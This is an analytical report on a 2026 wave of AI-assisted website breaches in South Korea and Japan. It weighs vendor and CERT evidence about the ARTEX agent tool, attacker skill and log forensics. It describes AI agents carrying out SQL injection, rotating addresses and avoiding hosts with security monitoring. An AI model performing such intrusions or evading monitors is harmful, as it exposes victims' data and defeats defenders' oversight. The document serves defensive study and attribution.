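South Korean police opened a formal investigation on 6 October, covering seven financial firms. By then the financial authorities had found 33 internet addresses that attackers had used, compared with two in CrowdStrike's account. One person could have used all 33, but they could just as easily have come from several attackers. One person could manage that many because agents can replace blocked addresses within minutes, as the security firm ReversingLabs found when it examined 184 copies of ARTEX that people had set up, according to The Hacker News. By mid-October the police had not established whether there was one attacker or several, and the regulators had not established whether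 AI was involved.

The FBI was more definite on 13 November, when it listed the attacks on South Korean financial institutions among the notable campaigns in which attackers had used ARTEX. It said the attacks had exposed information on about 67,000 people. That is very close to the figure of at least 68,000 that Smalley gave on 6 October, when the public knew of breaches at about seven firms. It is also slightly more than the combined total of 65,000 for Shinhan (25,000) and Yegaram Savings Bank (40,000).

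The FBI's figure therefore probably describes the first group of victims, even though South Korea's count had reached 37 firms a week before the FBI published its notice. There is good evidence for ARTEX in some of the early breaches, but not enough to extend that finding to all 37 firms.

### How skilled was the attacker?

Meyers told Korean reporters on 8 October that the attacker's technical level was not high. When asked in his 20 October interview with Moon what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, he answered, "All of it." The work included finding weaknesses in websites and carrying out SQL injection. Meyers said that people used to need "a lot of skills" to do this by hand, and that here the AI had done it for the attacker.

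Meyers's team had read the session records, so its findings are strong evidence about who did the work. They are weaker evidence about what the attacker could have done alone. In their accounts of the report, Coker, The Korea Times and Claims Journal mention no failed attempt by hand before the AI took over.

Meyers also said at the 8 October briefing that there was nothing really new about attacks with AI, since attackers were using familiar techniques and the agents had only increased the speed and volume, 방 reported. This seems to conflict with "All of it", but both can be true, because a 20-year-old technique can still be new to the person using it. But if AI has generally changed only the speed and volume of attacks, the South Korean attacker is not a typical example of what AI does for criminals.

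Some details in the records suggest the attacker was inexperienced. The attacker asked an AI model where people sell stolen Korean data and, according to BleepingComputer, had no specific plan for making money from it. A professional data thief would normally have thought about buyers first. The attacker also left private files where anyone could read them, and used the same AI tools for a bank robbery and a CV.

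Most of these mistakes, though, reflect inexperience with crime. Selling stolen data and covering one's tracks take different skills from breaking into a website. A competent penetration tester who had never committed a crime might well ask the same question about buyers, and might be careless about servers after never having had a reason to hide.

Other details suggest that the attacker had at least some technical ability. The attacker ran two servers, installed a tool that was only weeks old, connected Claude Code to models from two other companies and probably arranged access to a third model through a reseller. None of this is difficult for someone who works with computers, and an AI model could have explained each step, but most people would not know to ask. The CV is also a hint, if its details are real, because applicants for security research jobs have usually studied some security,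 though they may exaggerate what they know.

The best guess is that the attacker was a technically literate person with little experience of crime, who left the attacks themselves to AI. Such a person would fall between the two pictures that dominated the public debate: the ordinary user described by Choi Kyoungjin, who simply asks a general-purpose model to find a weakness, and the expert who uses AI to save time. If this is right, AI has lowered the bar for people who can already set up a server and follow technical instructions. That would be a serious change, because far more people can do that than can break into a bank.

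### A vendor's reading of unpublished files

CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks like these. Meyers told 방 that he had come to South Korea to strengthen the company's position there and had met large technology firms, financial institutions and government agencies. He also mentioned a new CrowdStrike product for detecting and responding to threats that involve AI. A story about a novice who robs banks with a free tool is useful for selling such a product.

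This is a reason for caution about the interpretation more than about the facts. CrowdStrike named particular models and files and published a phone number that reporters could call, and inventing such details would be risky for the company. Some of Meyers's comments also made AI sound less frightening. He said that ordinary monitoring software can still track attackers who use agents, and he blamed the attacker's success on the victims' poor security. But CrowdStrike sells monitoring software, so even these reassuring comments were in line with its business.

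Judging whether an attacker is "unskilled" involves much more opinion than identifying the model named in a configuration file. The South Korean officials who suspected ARTEX in early October were talking about the tool, and President Lee's remark that people can now hack without specialised skills was about AI in general. In November the FBI wrote that ARTEX enables people with minimal expertise to carry out complex attacks, but it cited earlier publications for this, so its notice is not clearly an independent judgement. The notice also did not describe the South Korean attacker as someone with minimal expertise.

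Other researchers could check Meyers's view if they had the session records. They could count how often the attacker stepped in, and see whether the attacker was correcting the agent's mistakes or just telling it to carry on. They could also look at how the attacker responded when an attack failed, since an expert would tend to suggest another approach, while a beginner would be more likely to paste in the error and ask what to do. There are good reasons not to publish the records in full, since they contain attack instructions and personal data from an unconfirmed suspect. But the judgement that the attacker had little skill comes from one company, and so far nobody outside the company has been able to test that judgement in public.

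### Careless attackers are easier to study

Even if Meyers is right about this attacker, the case may not be typical, because attackers who leave their records open are probably less skilled than the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the criminals who use AI agents are beginners and 80% are experienced, and that 30% of the beginners leave their records open but only 3% of the experienced attackers do. Out of 1,000 attackers, researchers could then read the records of 60 beginners and 24 experienced attackers. About 71% of the cases they could study would involve beginners, although beginners make up only a fifth of all the attackers.

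The real proportions are unknown, and few cases are known. In October Meyers said that CrowdStrike was tracking at least six attackers or groups that use AI agents, and that it had found twice as many in the previous three months as in the three months before. He called the known cases the tip of the iceberg. He may be right, but the undiscovered cases could mainly involve attackers who are better at hiding. Geller reported CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. That may also be right, but the forecast is especially vulnerable to this problem if it is based on cases in which the attackers were careless.

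CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a second ARTEX case, involving a different kind of user. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a group with links to China that has been active since 2021, so its members are not beginners. The group used ARTEX, mostly with DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. According to Trent, it did this within 11 days, starting on 17 October. A human operator directed the agents, which deliberately avoided computers with security monitoring software.

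The attackers in the two cases used the same tool and the same family of models but had very different levels of experience, so finding ARTEX on a server is almost no help in telling a beginner from a professional. The espionage case also suggests that the attackers who carelessly expose their records include some experienced ones, because CrowdStrike must have seen some record of the group's use of ARTEX to report how many tokens it had spent on planning.

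## Searches for attack servers aimed at Japan

In the South Korean case, researchers could read what one attacker had asked AI tools to do. The public evidence from Japan covers many more servers but contains much less about the people who ran them. Most of it comes from two investigations. GMO's security arm traced attacks on Japanese companies to their source and published its findings on 19 October. JPCERT/CC began a wider search with security firms abroad in early October, and the news agency Kyodo reported the results in mid-November.

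### How investigators find the servers

An attack server has to connect to the website it attacks, and the website's logs normally record the address of the connection. Investigators can trace that address, but sometimes it leads only to a go-between. 春夏冬 reported that JPCERT/CC saw connections that came through the anonymity network Tor or through home internet lines. If the address belongs to the attacker's own server, investigators can check what else is running on it.

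Researchers can also search for attack servers without starting from a victim. Companies such as Censys contact addresses all over the internet and record the responses. A researcher who knows what a hacking tool's login page looks like can search those records for it. In *Hunting for enemy infrastructure in Japan*, disconinja (2025) used Censys to look for servers that attackers use to control computers they have broken into, and found 14 in Japan in one week of March 2025. Five were labeled as Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing program that criminals also use. These servers could have had targets anywhere, and attacks on Japan can come from servers in any country.

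Investigators usually have to see inside a server to find out whom it is attacking, and some operators leave their files exposed. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) describes three servers on which the security company's researchers found tools, target lists, results and command histories. Careful operators are harder to find, so these searches are biased towards careless attackers, as the South Korean records are.

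### GMO's seven servers

Daiki Fukumori, who heads GMO's cybercrime centre, had concluded from victims' logs that AI was probably involved in the Japanese attacks. His team then examined a server behind some of the break-ins and found ARTEX on it. The operator had targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same sector. Almost all of the server's targets that GMO could observe were in Japan.

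Fukumori concluded from this and CrowdStrike's report that the attackers plan their campaigns by country and industry, and set up a separate server for each one. His team searched for more servers on that basis and found six from which someone was using AI mainly against Japanese companies. One was aimed at insurance and finance and another at online shops. The main targets of the other four included sellers of digital gifts, reward-point businesses, printers, schools and logistics firms. GMO's post shows that ARTEX was on the first server, but does not name the AI tool on these six.

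Eight of the companies that GMO confirmed as targets had announced data leaks in September or October. The title of GMO's post makes the broader claim that AI was behind many of the sources of the recent attacks. That fairly describes seven servers, but the eight companies are a small part of the hundreds that reported cyber incidents in Japan in 2026.

### JPCERT/CC's count of 1,000

According to 春夏冬, JPCERT/CC described three servers on 15 October. On the first, someone had taken apart an Android app to find the systems behind it and test them for a weakness. The second held several apps and the software for analysing them. The third contained files for attacking databases and mail systems, but had no direct connection to the wave of attacks in Japan. On 21 October, JPCERT/CC published an English post, *Recent AI-Assisted Cyber Attacks in Japan*.

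JPCERT/CC's updated public alert, two days later, named Cairn and CyberStrikeAI, two programs similar to ARTEX, and listed nine addresses that attackers had apparently used, the earliest from 23 September. Seven had end dates, six of them on 19 or 20 October. GMO published its findings on 19 October, so the operators may have seen the news and switched addresses. But JPCERT/CC may also have stopped collecting data around then to prepare its update.

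By November, JPCERT/CC had found many more suspected attack servers online, about 1,000 since October, and was tracking 600 to 700 of them, according to the Kyodo story *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) in The Straits Times. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX.

Not all of those servers were aimed at Japan. JPCERT/CC thought their operators might have targeted websites worldwide, and one of the three servers it described in October stored an app meant for users outside Japan. The count also doesn't show whether the number of such servers was rising, because the search only began in October and there is no earlier figure for comparison.

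JPCERT/CC counted far fewer servers than the 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles, perhaps because it left out servers that showed no sign of an attack. Kyodo did not report JPCERT/CC's criteria.

### From a tool on a server to a stolen database

A person who installs ARTEX on a server is not necessarily a criminal. JPCERT/CC noted that the nine addresses in its alert might have been in legitimate use by the time of its investigation.

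The evidence of criminal use is better for GMO's first server, because GMO found it by investigating break-ins. There is also some evidence for the servers in JPCERT/CC's count. Kyodo reported that they appeared to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files, which can contain the details needed to connect to a database, but it did not report how many of the 1,000 servers behaved this way.

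One server in the count contained traces of a programming tool from Anthropic, presumably Claude Code. Kyodo took this as a sign that attackers had used AI to improve their hacking. That may be right, but Claude Code has many uses and can run other companies' models. Traces on one server among hundreds are also very weak evidence that the tool mattered much to the attacks.

The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that Trend Micro found the operator of one server had tested at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. These organisations were targets, but they did not necessarily all lose data.

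The eight companies in GMO's post are a stronger case, since someone targeted them and they did lose data. The match is still weaker evidence than it seems, because a different attacker may have broken in. GMO also started from break-ins, so at least one victim was bound to appear among the server's targets. For each company, logs showing data sent to the server's address would confirm the link.

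It is tempting to use the eight companies to estimate how often the attacks succeed. The calculation would be simple:

success rate = companies breached from these servers ÷ companies targeted from these servers

GMO published neither number. The first server had about 20 targets, but the eight companies come from the targets GMO had confirmed across its investigation, and GMO gave no total for all seven servers. If all eight were among the first server's 20 targets, the rate could be 40%. If each server had 20 different targets, the rate would be about 6% (8 of 140). With 500 different targets per server, it would be about 0.2%.

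The numerator is also uncertain. Eight is too high if other attackers breached some of those companies, and too low if some victims had not noticed or announced a theft by 19 October. GMO's figures are compatible with a rate of 40%, which would suggest carefully chosen targets or a very capable tool, and with a rate of 0.2%, which would suggest attackers who try every target they can.

### Was one group behind several breaches?

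GMO concluded that a single group had carried out attacks that harmed several companies. A weaker claim, that one attacker was responsible for at least two of the breaches, is probably right. If attackers used the seven servers to target all eight companies, they must have targeted at least two from the same server. The weaker claim holds if that server's operator stole the data of both.

It is much harder to show that one group ran all seven servers. GMO's best evidence is that the targets are divided by industry, with some overlap, which looks like one organisation sharing out the work. Gifts are among the main targets of three of the six later servers, and online shopping is among those of two. Gift codes and reward points are easy to turn into money, so unconnected thieves might choose the same businesses.

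GMO's search method also makes the six servers look more alike than they otherwise would. Fukumori's team looked for machines that resembled the first, with AI tools and mostly Japanese targets. A search like that will find similar servers whether they are all run by one group or by seven different ones.

A password or login key shared by all seven servers, or a single account that had paid for them, would be far more convincing evidence. GMO mentions no such evidence in its post. It did pass its information to law enforcement, and police can demand payment records from hosting companies, which a private firm generally cannot.

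Even if one group ran the seven servers, it would not account for the whole wave in Japan. JPCERT/CC cautioned that the incidents did not all involve the same method. It suspected that attackers were checking each target for known weaknesses rather than exploiting a single flaw the victims shared.

### Did the same attacker hit both countries?

GMO inferred that attackers were using the same methods against Japanese companies as against South Korean banks. This does not imply that the same people attacked both countries.

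Both cases involved ARTEX, which was still fairly rare, and they targeted neighbouring countries within a few weeks of each other. But any ARTEX user could have attacked Japan. If, for illustration, 100 equally active criminals had the tool, two ARTEX attack servers picked at random would belong to the same criminal about 1% of the time. The timing and region make a connection more likely than that, but they don't establish one.

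The most obvious objection to the idea that one attacker was behind the hacks in both countries is that the server GMO examined was aimed almost entirely at Japan. GMO's answer is that an attacker who sets up a new server for each country would leave no South Korean banks on the Japanese one. But two unrelated attackers would leave the same evidence. GMO wrote "almost", so there may have been a few foreign targets, and it would be useful to know whether any were South Korean.

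Comparing the language models used in the two countries might have helped, since the South Korean attacker had connected an unusual mix of them. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because, as 梅林 (2026) pointed out in *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI 攻撃者が自律型侵入テスト「ARTEX」を悪用 GMOイエラエ調査*, GMO did not name the models used in Japan.

Use of Chinese is weak evidence that attacks have the same operator, because many people speak Chinese and the tools often come from China. CrowdStrike thought the attacker in the South Korean hacks probably spoke Chinese, and the three servers Trend Micro examined had Chinese-language features in common, according to TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). But Trend Micro found no evidence that the three servers shared an operator.

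One attacker may have hit both countries, but there is little public evidence for it. It is at least as likely that several attackers started using the same free tool at about the same time. On 19 October, GMO was still investigating whether the attackers had also targeted other countries.

### Who runs 1,000 servers?

A count of servers does not measure how many people are behind them. JPCERT/CC's *JSAC2026 -Day 2-* (2026) summarises a conference talk on ready-made services for phishing, in which criminals set up fake login pages to steal passwords. The services come with installation scripts, so customers can put up a server and take it down again quickly. According to the talk, these services lower the technical barrier to phishing and make it more efficient. Easy installation therefore brings in beginners, but it also lets an experienced group run far more servers than before.

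The 1,000 servers could belong to as many as 1,000 people, with one each. They could also belong to only about 36 operators, if each ran five servers at a time and replaced each one after eight days. Half of the ARTEX consoles in the larger count were reachable for eight days or less. At that rate, each operator would use roughly 28 servers in the approximately 45 days between the start of October and mid-November.

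JPCERT/CC is tracking 600 to 700 servers. If each server lasted eight days, fewer than 200 of the 1,000 would be online at any moment. So if all the tracked servers are still running, they must last much longer than eight days, and 36 operators would need far more than five each. But JPCERT/CC may also be tracking addresses that are no longer active.

A thousand newcomers would mean that AI tools had drawn many people into attacking websites, though it would still be unclear how many of them ever got in. A few dozen practised groups would mean that existing criminals had found a way to attack more targets. That might be no better for victims, but the bar for cybercriminals would not have moved. The attackers could easily be a mix of a few large operators and many people trying out a tool they had seen in the news.

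Kyodo's story gives no estimate of the number of operators. An operator who connects ARTEX to a paid language model has to enter a key that identifies the customer, so investigators could narrow the number down by looking for duplicate keys. The same key on 50 servers would point to one operator or one reseller.

### How skilled are the operators?

Neither GMO nor JPCERT/CC measured the skill of the people behind the servers. Ken Sajo, an analyst at JPCERT/CC, told Kyodo that the use of AI in cyberattacks is at an early stage and that more sophisticated attacks will follow. His forecast is consistent with either beginners or experts carrying out those attacks. Kyodo also wrote that advanced AI has made hacking easier, but this was background and not a result of the count.

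Trend Micro's study comes closer to answering the question, because its researchers could examine the operators' files. AI did much more of the work on some of the three servers than on others.

| When the server was active | Who did the work | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| A short period in October 2026 | 44 AI agents on the CyberStrikeAI platform, from finding weaknesses to stealing data and writing reports | At least 19 organisations, mostly in Japan; the operator also attacked Taiwan and Hong Kong |
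| 24 days in August and September 2026 | A person, with a language model to speed up planning and tool-making | A mapping server that still had its default password, among others; AI services |
| At least six campaigns, January to October 2026 | A person, with AI only for writing tools and scripts | Network equipment and other exposed systems; lists included organisations in Europe, Qatar and Colombia |

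The researchers described the third operator as experienced. That person's campaigns began in January, half a year before ARTEX was released, and AI played only a small part in them. At least some of the recent attacks on Japan therefore came from someone who hardly needed AI.

The first server would be the best place to look for a beginner, since the agents did nearly everything, but its operator's skill is also the hardest to judge. The platform automatically produced a report on every target, in the same format and with an index of the evidence. A few years ago, such reports would have suggested a disciplined professional, but these reflect the quality of the software rather than the skill of its user.

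The second operator was trying to get AI computing power cheaply by breaking into other people's AI services. Stealing access would be one way to avoid the token costs that CrowdStrike saw as the main limit on bigger campaigns. This method would also favour attackers who can already break into systems.

Fukumori, whose team found ARTEX in Japan, said in mid-October that AI making attacks easy for anyone only partly explained the surge, 梅林 reported. He thought skilled attackers had also carefully studied where companies' defences fail to match current attacks, and were making full use of AI to exploit the gaps. For example, GMO had seen attackers switch between hundreds of internet addresses to avoid being blocked. That could be the work of experts, but AI agents can now replace blocked addresses themselves.

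## Signs of AI in the victims' access logs

Most victims have a log of the requests their website received. In early October, before anyone had announced finding ARTEX on a server aimed at Japan, several security firms argued from such logs that AI was probably involved in the attacks in Japan.

### What a log records

An access log has one line for each request that reaches a website. The line usually gives the time, the sender's address, the page or function requested, a code for success or failure, and the size of the reply. It also includes a label naming the visitor's software, such as a particular browser, but attackers can put anything there. An AI agent that spends eight seconds deciding what to try next leaves an eight-second gap in the log, as would a person who stopped to think for that long.

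Analysts look at how fast the requests arrive and whether each one depends on the site's previous reply. A person working by hand adapts to the replies, but slowly. A simple script, which sends a fixed list of requests, is fast but doesn't adapt. Traffic that is both fast and adaptive looks like the work of an AI agent, but it could also come from a person who runs scripts and uses the replies to decide what to run next.

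Some patterns would be hard to explain without AI. Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026) describes JADEPUFFER, a ransomware attack reported in July in which an AI agent is said to have done everything from breaking in to leaving the ransom note. When a step failed, the agent diagnosed the error and tried a fix within tens of seconds. A human expert might manage that once or twice, but not repeatedly. In a victim's log, this pattern would appear as a long run of failures, each followed almost at once by a request that corrected the mistake.

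### The joint assessment by three firms

The most widely read analysis of the Japanese attacks is *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について* (瀬治山, 2026), published on 7 October on the security research blog of Macnica, a technology company. It draws on logs and casework, with help from experts at Itochu Cyber & Intelligence and SecureSky Technology. The attackers observed explored each site widely, using its pages and functions much as a visitor would, and tried whatever might expose data rather than looking for one particular flaw. Some had taken apart phone apps so that their requests would look like the app's own. Attackers sometimes tried to extract data while they were still exploring.

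The experts had found no log or trace that proved the use of AI. But according to a summary by ITmedia AI＋, they thought AI use was harder to deny than to accept, because attackers of all kinds already use AI routinely and people could not realistically carry out such a broad search by hand.

The first point is about attackers in general and doesn't depend on the logs. The point about breadth is based on the evidence, but it only rules out people working by hand, because automated scanners have searched huge numbers of websites for years.

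A better argument in the blog post is based on the kind of flaw the attackers looked for. Recent attacks on websites had mostly relied on weak or stolen passwords and on known holes in software that many sites share. Attackers used flaws unique to one site less often because someone had to study each site to find them. A scanner can check thousands of sites for the same known hole, but it can't determine that a particular booking page should never show one customer another customer's reservations. Finding such flaws on many sites takes either a lot of skilled labour or software capable of some judgement.

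How much work each attacker had to do depends on how many attackers there were. 瀬治山 saw signs that some of the attacks were connected, including shared source addresses, and suspected that attackers were reusing successful methods on similar sites. AI would be the obvious explanation if a handful of people had examined all these sites, but dozens of unconnected groups could each have examined a few with ordinary tools.

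Kazuhiro Nakanishi of Akamai suspected AI because the attacks seemed to chain minor weaknesses together. He told ITmedia NEWS that earlier human attacks tended to try a single method, such as exploiting one serious flaw, on many targets. But he was judging largely from companies' announcements, which are a poor guide to method. Of the 81 incidents that 瀬治山 counted since July, 65 came with too little explanation to classify how the attacker got in.

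Nakanishi thinks the absence of AI would be odd, but he also cautions that outsiders cannot identify it in any single incident. These views are compatible, because someone can be confident that most of a hundred attackers use AI without being able to name one who does. That confidence comes mainly from knowing which tools attackers have, so a victim's log adds little to it.

Masakatsu Morii, a professor emeritus at Kobe University who advises the city of Kobe on cyberattacks, gave AI less weight. He said it was not the only cause of the leaks and would not be a major threat to organisations that dealt properly with known weaknesses, INTERNET Watch reported on 2 November. His comments leave open whether the attackers used AI.

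### 326 addresses in 40 minutes

On 9 October, Cyber Security Cloud, a Japanese web security company, published a more detailed analysis of one attacker's traffic. It searched traffic recorded between 18 September and 8 October for two addresses that the Macnica blog had told companies to look for. The records were incomplete, especially for the first eleven days. Because the search started from Macnica's addresses, the report is not fully independent of Macnica's work.

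The company found that an attacker had used 326 addresses to send more than 1,200 requests in about 40 minutes, or roughly 30 requests a minute and an average of fewer than four per address. It saw several attacks of this size. It attributed the requests to one attacker because they reused the same identifier. The strength of that evidence depends on what the identifier was. A login session would be strong evidence, but a fingerprint of the attacker's software would match anyone running the same program.

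In the company's example, the attacker first tried SQL injection to get past the login or extract data. When that failed, the attacker logged in with an account apparently created beforehand and tried SQL injection on the functions open to members. When that also failed, the attacker looked for a way to take other users' points on sites with a points scheme. The attacker left after one round of attempts, and the company did not see the attacker return to the same site on another day.

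The methods also varied a lot from site to site. On some sites, the attacker used a well-known free program that automates SQL injection. On others, the requests came from a general command-line tool or from code in a language used for phone apps. The attacker disguised some of the traffic as coming from Windows browsers or Android phones.

Cyber Security Cloud thought there were too many requests for a person working by hand. But it saw neither the short bursts nor the regular patterns it would expect from an attack tool, and the attacker tried a different approach when something failed. It concluded that an AI agent, or something close to one, might be responsible. The company said it had inferred this from the attacker's behaviour and had found no direct trace of AI.

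### Could a skilled person with scripts leave the same trace?

For the most part, yes. The table compares three possible sources of the traffic.

| Feature of the traffic | Fixed script | Skilled person running scripts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 requests a minute | Yes, if slowed down | Yes | Yes |
| 326 addresses, few requests from each | Yes, with a pool of addresses | Yes | Yes |
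| No regular rhythm | Yes, with random pauses | Yes | Yes |
| New approach after a failure | Only if planned in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Going after points where a site has them | Only if written for that site | Yes | Yes |
| Different methods for different sites | No | Yes, with preparation for each | Yes |
| A fresh decision at nearly every request (suggested, not demonstrated) | No | No | Yes |

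Speed is weak evidence of AI use in this case. Thirty requests a minute is slow for software, since a script can easily send that many in a second. A person might also reach that rate, because opening a single web page can make a browser send dozens of requests automatically. Whether 1,200 requests is a lot depends on how many the attacker sent deliberately.

The changing addresses are even weaker evidence of AI, because attackers can rent access to large pools of addresses and have software switch between them. They usually do this so that no single address sends enough requests to raise an alarm, and the company warned that monitoring based on the number of requests per address could miss this attack.

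Identifying the attacker's tools does not help much either, because agents often use the same tools as people. If the log shows a program that automates SQL injection, a person or an agent could have started it.

The change of approach is more interesting, but the published example contains only about three changes: from attacking the login to using a real account, then to attacking the members' functions, and finally to the points. If they all happened within one 40-minute attack, a person would have had to make a decision about every ten minutes while scripts sent the requests. The account also suggests planning, because someone who creates an account before an attack probably expects to need it.

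At the other extreme, the attacker might have read every reply and chosen the next request based on it. That would take a decision every two seconds for 40 minutes, which no person could keep up. The case that the attacker used AI depends on how many decisions were really made, between three and 1,200. Cyber Security Cloud said the attacker seemed to judge the responses one by one, which would put the number near 1,200, but the stages it listed account for only three decisions.

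Programs that automate SQL injection without AI also check how a site responds and choose their next test accordingly, though only from tests their programmers wrote. It would be stronger evidence of AI if the attacker had responded sensibly to something no programmer could have foreseen, such as an unusual rule in one shop's points scheme.

The variety across sites is the hardest feature for a person with scripts to reproduce, because each site needs its own preparation. One expert could do this for a few sites, but doing it for hundreds would be slow. The company did not say how many sites this attacker had visited. It noticed that no address attacked several sites at the same time, and took this as a sign of a single attacker. A person attacking one site at a time would produce that pattern, but so would an agent that used different addresses for each site.

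Defenders with complete logs could learn more by comparing the repeated attacks. A script run twice against the same kind of site sends nearly the same requests in nearly the same order. An agent's requests are more likely to vary, because language models don't always make the same choice in the same situation. A person's requests would vary more than a script's but less than an agent's.

### How much ARTEX confirmed

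GMO's security arm also judged on 14 October that AI was very likely behind the attacks, based on logs it had examined while investigating break-ins. Five days later, GMO said that the ARTEX server supported this inference.

GMO committed itself to a conclusion before it announced the discovery, which counts in the method's favour. But CrowdStrike had published its account of ARTEX in South Korea a week before GMO's first post, so GMO had reasons besides its logs to expect AI.

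A correct guess is also less impressive if the answer is nearly always the same. Suppose that when a good analyst of logs says "AI", the analyst is right 95% of the time. Someone whose method is worthless, and who says "AI" about every attack, will be right as often as attackers really use it. One confirmed case then favours the good method by this ratio:

likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ share of attackers who use AI

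If 30% of attackers use AI, the ratio is about 3, and the confirmation is moderately good evidence that the analyst can read logs. The ratio falls to 1.06 if 90% of attackers use AI, and the confirmation then provides almost no evidence of that skill. Experts who think it would be strange for attackers not to use AI should therefore be the least impressed by GMO's success.

Finding ARTEX on the server also doesn't prove that ARTEX sent the requests in the victims' logs, because the operator may have used other programs on the same machine. Investigators could check by matching the times of the agent's actions with those in a victim's log, but GMO mentions no such match in its post. The six other servers GMO found don't test the method either, because GMO was looking for servers with AI on them.

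A proper test of whether analysts can recognize AI use from logs would have to include attacks made without AI, so that researchers could count false positives. They could collect logs from an experiment like the one by Yu and colleagues, in which some people had AI and others did not, then remove the names and ask analysts to sort the logs by whether AI was used. It would be especially useful to know how often analysts mistook a good human tester for an AI agent.

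Analysts can also miss AI use that did occur. One of the three operators that Trend Micro studied used AI only to write tools and scripts. A script written by AI sends the same kind of traffic as any other script, so a victim's log would probably contain no sign of that help. This matters when judging skill, because a beginner could get past a first obstacle by asking a chatbot for a script and running it by hand.

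### What the logs say about skill

In the attack that Cyber Security Cloud described, the attacker tried sensible things in a sensible order, spread the requests thinly and left after one round. If a person planned this, they were fairly competent, but if an AI agent chose the steps, the log mostly reflects the agent's competence. An analyst who becomes more confident that AI ran an attack should therefore become less sure whether the person behind it was skilled.

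A clumsy intrusion doesn't reliably show that the intruder was a beginner. 瀬治山 noted that some of the intruders had been rough, overloading systems or triggering notifications to customers, and that this may have helped victims discover the attacks. Amateurs who didn't know how to supervise an agent might cause such trouble, but so might experienced thieves with hundreds of targets, who would lose little if one target noticed.

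A log of failed attempts is also weak evidence that AI lowers the bar for cybercriminals, even if an AI agent made all of them. In Cyber Security Cloud's example, both SQL injection attempts failed, and the company reported only that the attacker had looked for a way to take points.

Logs would be more useful for judging skill if they covered the same attacker before and after the switch to AI. If someone failed to break into sites with older tools in the spring, then got into similar sites with an agent in October, AI would be a likely reason, although practice might be another. Cyber Security Cloud's records begin on 18 September, about two months after the release of ARTEX. 瀬治山 advised companies to start by checking roughly the last month of their logs. That is sensible for finding a recent theft, but a company would need logs from before the summer to see how an attacker had changed.

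## Counts of cyber incidents before and during the wave

National statistics make it possible to compare the wave with the months before it, which one company's logs usually don't. If AI has let many new people break into companies, break-ins should have become more common, especially the kinds that used to take training.

### Japan up to September

The Reuters article that set out the case that AI lowers the bar for cybercriminals used figures from TrendAI, the business-security arm of Trend Micro. TrendAI counted 86 incidents in Japan in September 2026, about 18% more than in August and 37% more than in July, according to The Straits Times. The total for the first nine months of 2026 was higher than the total for all of 2025.

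The percentages imply about 73 incidents in August (86 ÷ 1.18) and 63 in July (86 ÷ 1.37). Counts this small go up and down by chance. If incidents happen independently of each other, the standard error of the difference between two months (the typical size of a chance difference) is roughly the square root of their sum:

- August to September: a rise of 13, with a standard error of √(86 + 73) ≈ 12.6
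- July to September: a rise of 23, with a standard error of √(86 + 63) ≈ 12.2

The rise since August is about one standard error, and a change at least that large would happen by chance about 30% of the time. For the rise since July, which is almost two standard errors, the figure is about 6%.

In reality many incidents are linked by a breach at a shared contractor. Trend Micro's *2024年年間セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2024) classed 213 of that year's 587 incidents (36%) as knock-on cases of this kind, and gave them as the main reason the total had grown. Announcements that come in batches make monthly totals jumpier:

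variance multiplier = (1 − s) + s × m

s is the share of announcements that come in batches, and m is the size of a batch. If a third of announcements come in batches of ten, the variance is multiplied by 2/3 + 10/3 = 4, so the standard error, its square root, doubles. The rise since August is then half a standard error, and the rise since July is about one. The monthly figures up to September are therefore weak evidence that attacks were increasing.

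The comparison with 2025 is more solid, although 2025 was a fairly quiet year. Trend Micro's *2025年の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025) put the total at 559, or about 47 a month, down from 622 in 2024. July, August and September 2026 had about 222 incidents, so for the nine-month total to pass 559, there must have been more than 337 between January and June, or at least 56 a month. That is 20% above the 2025 average. Other AI tools may have contributed to the increase, but ARTEX, the one that investigators found on the attack servers, cannot have started it because it did not come out until July.

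### The jump in October

Trend Micro counted 233 incidents in October, 2.4 times the previous monthly record, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Japan hit by record cyberattack wave* (2026). The previous record was set in September 2024, so it must have been about 97 incidents. September 2026, the month Reuters cited, therefore had fewer incidents than September 2024, before anyone had ARTEX.

In October, by contrast, announcements rose by 147 from September. That increase is more than eight standard errors, or about four if linked announcements double the standard error. Trend Micro had found that announcements tend to increase towards the end of the year, but by much less than this.

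On 26 October, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office reported that data leaks through web systems had surged that month, while ransomware continued at a high level, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026). Attackers were searching websites thoroughly for a way in, then going through the databases behind them for personal data. ARTEX can carry out this sort of attack, and the office thought it likely that attackers had used AI. Japan's statistics for October therefore show more attacks of the kind one would expect if AI were helping.

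The counts also show more linked incidents. CloudGate UNO's *月間サイバー攻撃レポート 2026年11月（2026年10月の状況）* (2026), from a Japanese login-security service, counted 114 attacks made public in October, up from an average of 30 a month over the previous six months. Of the 114, 31 started with a breach at a cloud service, contractor or group company, compared with only three in those six months combined. Linked incidents account for more than a third of the increase, but other cases also rose, from about 30 a month to 83.

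### Old break-ins and new announcements

Trend Micro counts attacks that victims have announced. It leaves out cases reported only in the press and counts several announcements about the same case as one incident. A company that lost data in July and announced it in October can therefore add to October's total. Trend Micro also revises its figures as companies announce older cases or correct earlier announcements.

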